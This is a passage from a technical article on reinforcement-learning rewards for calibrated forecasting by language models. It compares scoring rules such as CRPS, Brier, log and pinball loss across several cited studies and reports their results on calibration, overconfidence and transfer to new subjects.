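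The unscaled replies were much too close together. For a calibrated model, the typical error of the average reply should roughly equal the standard deviation of the replies. The table divides that error by the standard deviation, using the figures Park and colleagues report for molecules.

| Test | Supervised | Squared-error reward | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility in water | 5.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
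| Hydration energy | 8.7 | 14 | 7.6 |
| Lipophilicity | 3.7 | 15 | 6.1 |

DAR kept much more spread than the squared-error reward on two of these tests, but its errors were still three to eight times as large as its spread. On lipophilicity, the spread matched the errors better with supervised training than with DAR.

The running-time test gave a similar result. DAR raised the share of programs whose true running time fell between the lowest and highest guesses from 37.7% to 53.6%. If the 12 guesses and the truth came from the same distribution, the truth would be equally likely to hold any rank from 1st to 13th, so that share would be 11 in 13, or 85%. This was also the only test where supervised training had a better CRPS than DAR, 0.307 against 0.339. Park and colleagues attribute DAR's worse score to a few very hard programs, because DAR scores slightly better than supervised training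 when the worst 2% are excluded. But an honest forecaster would have given wide ranges for those programs.

Repetition may be one cause. With batches of 256, a full run of 300 steps would go through the 6,000 training programs about 13 times. Once a model has memorised an answer, it gets the best CRPS by making every guess equal to that answer, so it learns to be certain and may stay certain on new questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained their model on each question only once, because repeating questions had led to severe overfitting.

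### A spread that one user never sees

Even if DAR worked perfectly, an assistant trained with it would express uncertainty only by varying its replies. It might tell one newsletter owner "450 subscribers" and another, with an identical newsletter, "2,300 subscribers", and neither would see any sign of doubt. The estimates would also be less accurate than necessary, because a number drawn at random from the newsletter belief is off by about 1,716 subscribers on average, compared with 1,126 for the median.

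The developer could sample many replies and either show the user their quantiles or train the model again on those quantiles, so that it learns to write "about 1,000, with an 80% chance of being between 278 and 3,602" in one reply. Park and colleagues did not try this.

They also switched off the model's written reasoning in their main tests. When they let a DAR-trained model reason before answering the solubility questions, its typical error rose from 0.73 to 1.01 and its answers varied less. They warn that this was a small model trained on a single task, so the result may not apply to a general assistant.

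### Stating probabilities for ordered bins

The model in *GPU Forecasters*, also from May 2026, states the distribution in its reply. It reads two programs for a graphics chip and predicts how much faster or slower the second will run, giving a probability for each of eight ordered bins, from much slower to more than four times as fast. A search for faster programs can use these predictions to limit testing to the most promising candidates.

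The team trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with three rewards. The first gave a point for ranking the right bin as most likely. The second added 1 minus the CRPS of the eight probabilities to that point, and the third added 1 minus their Brier score instead. With either addition, reporting honest probabilities earns the highest expected reward, because the bin that is truly most likely also has the best chance of earning the point. The table shows the results on 480 new programs for the same six tasks.

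| Training | Calibration error | Average error in predicted speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.441 | 0.643 |
| Correctness only | 0.410 | 0.761 |
| Correctness plus CRPS | 0.416 | 0.743 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0.335 | 0.773 |

Adding the CRPS gave no better calibration than rewarding correctness alone. Adding the Brier score helped much more, but stated confidence still differed from accuracy by about a third. All three rewards increased the error in the predicted speed-up, which depends only on the most likely bin.

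The team had expected the CRPS to rank candidates better, because it gives partial credit for probability placed near the right bin. The disappointing result may be due to the small scale of the CRPS, which is averaged here over the seven boundaries between bins. Suppose two neighbouring bins are equally likely to be right. Giving each a probability of 50%, rather than putting 100% on one, improves the expected reward by 0.25 under the Brier score but only 0.036 under the CRPS. The right bin earns a full point in both cases. In a run of only 20 steps, noise could easily outweigh an incentive that weak.

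The use of calibration error as the measure also favoured the Brier score. Calibration error compares the probability of the top bin with how often that bin is right, so it ignores improvements in the rest of the distribution. A developer could test the CRPS more fairly by multiplying it by seven and checking the coverage of ranges built from several bins. Honest probabilities would still be the best report after the multiplication.

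### Five proper rules and one base model

The weight a reward gives to different errors matters even when every reward being compared favours honesty. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about the news, using a different proper scoring rule each time. They kept the data, number of steps and other settings the same, and tested the resulting models on 965 other questions.

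In the table, discrimination is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't.

| Reward | Calibration error | Brier score (lower is better) | Discrimination | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.043 | 0.165 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 | 0.735 | 363 |
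| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.168 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score significantly, but Beta(8,8) barely improved calibration. The way it weights probability thresholds may explain this. A proper score for an event can be built by adding up penalties over thresholds, such as the 10% threshold of someone who would act on a one-in-ten risk. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while Beta(8,8) concentrates on those near 50% and gives a 5% threshold only about a hundred-thousandth of the weight it gives a 50% threshold. Under Beta(8,8), a model therefore gains almost nothing by distinguishing a 2% chance from a 10% chance, even though reporting the probability it believes still gives the best expected score.

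The smaller differences may be due to chance, because the team trained each model in the table only once. When they repeated the log and Brier runs three times each, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. Their average calibration error was also lower, at 0.043 against 0.066, although one of the three log runs reached 0.063.

The two rewards differed more consistently in the kinds of error they left. Turtel's team used a statistical model to divide forecasting errors into bias, noise and a lack of relevant information. Brier-trained models made more use of relevant information, while log-trained models had less bias and noise, and this pattern held in the repeated runs. Taking the median of five replies also improved every model's Brier score, so a single reply evidently contains some noise that averaging can remove.

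### What dividing by the spread did in practice

GRPO's division by the spread of rewards can push forecasts towards extremes, as the previous section explained. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a betting site, with the Brier score as its reward. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the probability scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were in those two tenths. The 39.3% figure alone doesn't prove overconfidence, because some events do deserve a forecast of 3%, but the model also gave a probability of zero to events that were merely unlikely.

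Removing the division made some replies switch between English and Chinese or break off into gibberish. The researchers added penalties for such replies and trained on 100,000 more questions, which made both faults less common. In that run, 13.1% of forecasts were in the extreme tenths.

*AlphaBet* provides a cleaner comparison. Ye and colleagues trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air to search old news and forecast events with several possible outcomes. They tested two rewards, the Brier score and the log score, and trained with and without the division for each. Their version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2.

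| Reward | Divided by the spread? | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 |

The untrained model scored 0.731 on the same questions, so training with the division seems to have made the forecasts worse. Unreadable replies explain part of the gap under the Brier reward, but the gap remained when Ye and colleagues compared only questions on which both models gave readable forecasts. As in earlier experiments, the share of correct top choices did not differ significantly. The models trained with the division were too sure of their choices.

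In its full run, without the division, *AlphaBet* lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's score was better by about 0.06. When the same model read articles found by the trained model instead of the untrained one, its score improved by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

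Ye and colleagues also got several training tasks from each known outcome. They asked about each of 1,028 events on several dates before the outcome was known, which gave 3,965 tasks. A model trained on only one date per event scored 0.668, compared with 0.626 for the model trained on all the dates. A developer training an assistant on newsletters could do the same by asking for a first-year forecast at launch, after three months and after six, and scoring all three against the same final count.

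### From event probabilities to ranges

Some of these lessons should apply to ranges. The CRPS is the Brier score added up over every threshold, so a forecast for a quantity is equivalent to a set of forecasts for events such as "more than 500 subscribers" and "more than 2,500 subscribers". If a model gives honest probabilities for enough thresholds, those probabilities also determine its quantiles.

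The Beta(8,8) result suggests checking how strongly a reward penalises errors in the tails. Under pinball loss, the expected loss added by a small error in a quantile is proportional to the probability density there. For the newsletter belief on a log scale, a small error in the 95th percentile therefore adds about a quarter as much expected loss as an equal error in the median, and one in the 99th percentile adds about a fifteenth as much. A model could set its median well and still learn its bounds slowly. Giving the outer quantiles more weight would strengthen the incentive to set the bounds accurately.

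Merrill and colleagues' strategy-game test showed, however, that good event forecasts don't guarantee good ranges. A model trained only on event probabilities hasn't been trained to set the bounds of a range.

Pinball loss has not shown an advantage in this setting so far. Park and colleagues tried it with a separate numeric output attached to the model, and its estimates were worse than those from the squared-error reward on all five of their tests. But they judged that version by its single best estimates rather than its coverage, and that version didn't train the model to write anything, so the result is weak evidence against rewarding quantiles stated in words.

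### Does the training transfer to new subjects?

An assistant gets questions on subjects its training never covered. RLCR, which adds a Brier penalty to the correctness reward, improved calibration less on unfamiliar tests than on familiar ones. The newer experiments add only a little evidence on this point.

The model in *AlphaBet* improved on a second benchmark, FutureX, without training on its questions. Its Brier score fell from 0.612 to 0.528, and its accuracy rose from 51.3% to 57.9%. This is good evidence of transfer to differently worded questions but weak evidence of transfer to new subjects, because both benchmarks ask about events in the same few months and the model searched the same news archive for both.

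Ye and colleagues also reproduced OpenForecaster, an earlier method that, much like RLCR, rewards a correct answer and an honest confidence in it. They trained it on 52,183 questions generated from news articles. Its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on *AlphaBet*'s own benchmark, although the latter difference is within the margin of error. The model was given articles during training but had to search for them at test time, when it made fewer searches and other tool calls than the untrained model (8.3 per forecast versus 12.4). The scoring may also have put it at a disadvantage, because it stated a probability for only one answer and the researchers divided the remaining probability equally among the others.

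There is even less evidence for numeric estimates. Park and colleagues trained a model on an artificial curve for inputs between −6 and 6, then tested it both inside and outside that interval. DAR followed the curve better outside the interval than the other two training methods did, but the task was the same. *GPU Forecasters* used new programs, but for the same six tasks it had trained on. Neither study tested whether a model that learns a calibrated spread for one kind of quantity also gives calibrated ranges for another.

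A developer could test this by withholding whole subjects, such as newsletter audiences, from training. The developer would train the model to state its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for prices, populations and sports results, with pinball loss on a log scale as the reward and no division by the spread, then count how many of its 90% ranges for newsletter audiences contained the answer. If coverage was close to 90% on the trained subjects but 70% on newsletters, the model would have learned how wide its ranges should be for particular subjects, rather than how to judge what it doesn't know.
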